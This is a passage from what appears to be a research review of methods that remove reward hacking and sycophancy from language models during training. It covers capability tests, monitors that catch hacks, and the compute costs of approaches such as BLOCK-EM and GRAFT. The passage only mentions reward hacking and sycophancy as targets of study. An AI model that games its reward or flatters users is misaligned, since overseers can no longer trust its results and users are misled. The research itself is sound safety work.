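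Evidence about how removal affects capability is more limited when the target is reward hacking. The reinforcement learning experiments that reported capability results mostly used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, though some toy experiments used 135 million. They mainly tested short programming problems, arithmetic puzzles and chess puzzles, which wouldn't reveal damage to a model's writing or its ability to handle longer projects.

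Some scores also limited how large a loss of capability could be measured. Llama-3.2-3B solved only 6.8% of LeetCode problems at best, so the test can't show whether an intervention would harm a stronger model's programming skills. Fel and colleagues' models solved 96–98% of the arithmetic games honestly, so training without the forbidden file could have added at most four points.

### Labels and computation

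Removal also takes work and computing time. BLOCK-EM needs an SAE and a model that already misbehaves. With one answer per prompt, screening 500 latents in both directions on 44 prompts requires 44,000 answers, and testing up to 80 shortlisted latents at 15 strengths requires about 106,000 more. Another model has to judge all of them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their latents for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so others can skip this search for that model. Training still needs an extra forward pass through the frozen copy at every step.

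GRAFT adds few parameters, about 0.7% for Qwen3-8B with both adapters. Its training on separate problems adds 64 rollouts to every 1,024. The harder requirements are a monitor that catches a reasonable variety of hacks and, ideally, a set of problems the developer knows have no loopholes.

Reading a direction from the model in training takes little compute, but a frozen reader has to process every rollout again. In one version of the arithmetic game, Fel and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model and used a larger, separate model, Qwen3.6-35B, to read all 512 rollouts in each update.

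Refitting a direction can take even more compute. For sycophancy, the researchers computed the direction from 4,706 labelled conversations and updated it every 10 steps during 975 steps of training. If every update used all of the conversations, this would take about 457,000 forward passes, compared with about 250,000 answers in the training data. These passes need no gradients, though, and the conversations were probably shorter than most of the training examples. A fixed direction, which needs no refitting, also worked in that experiment.
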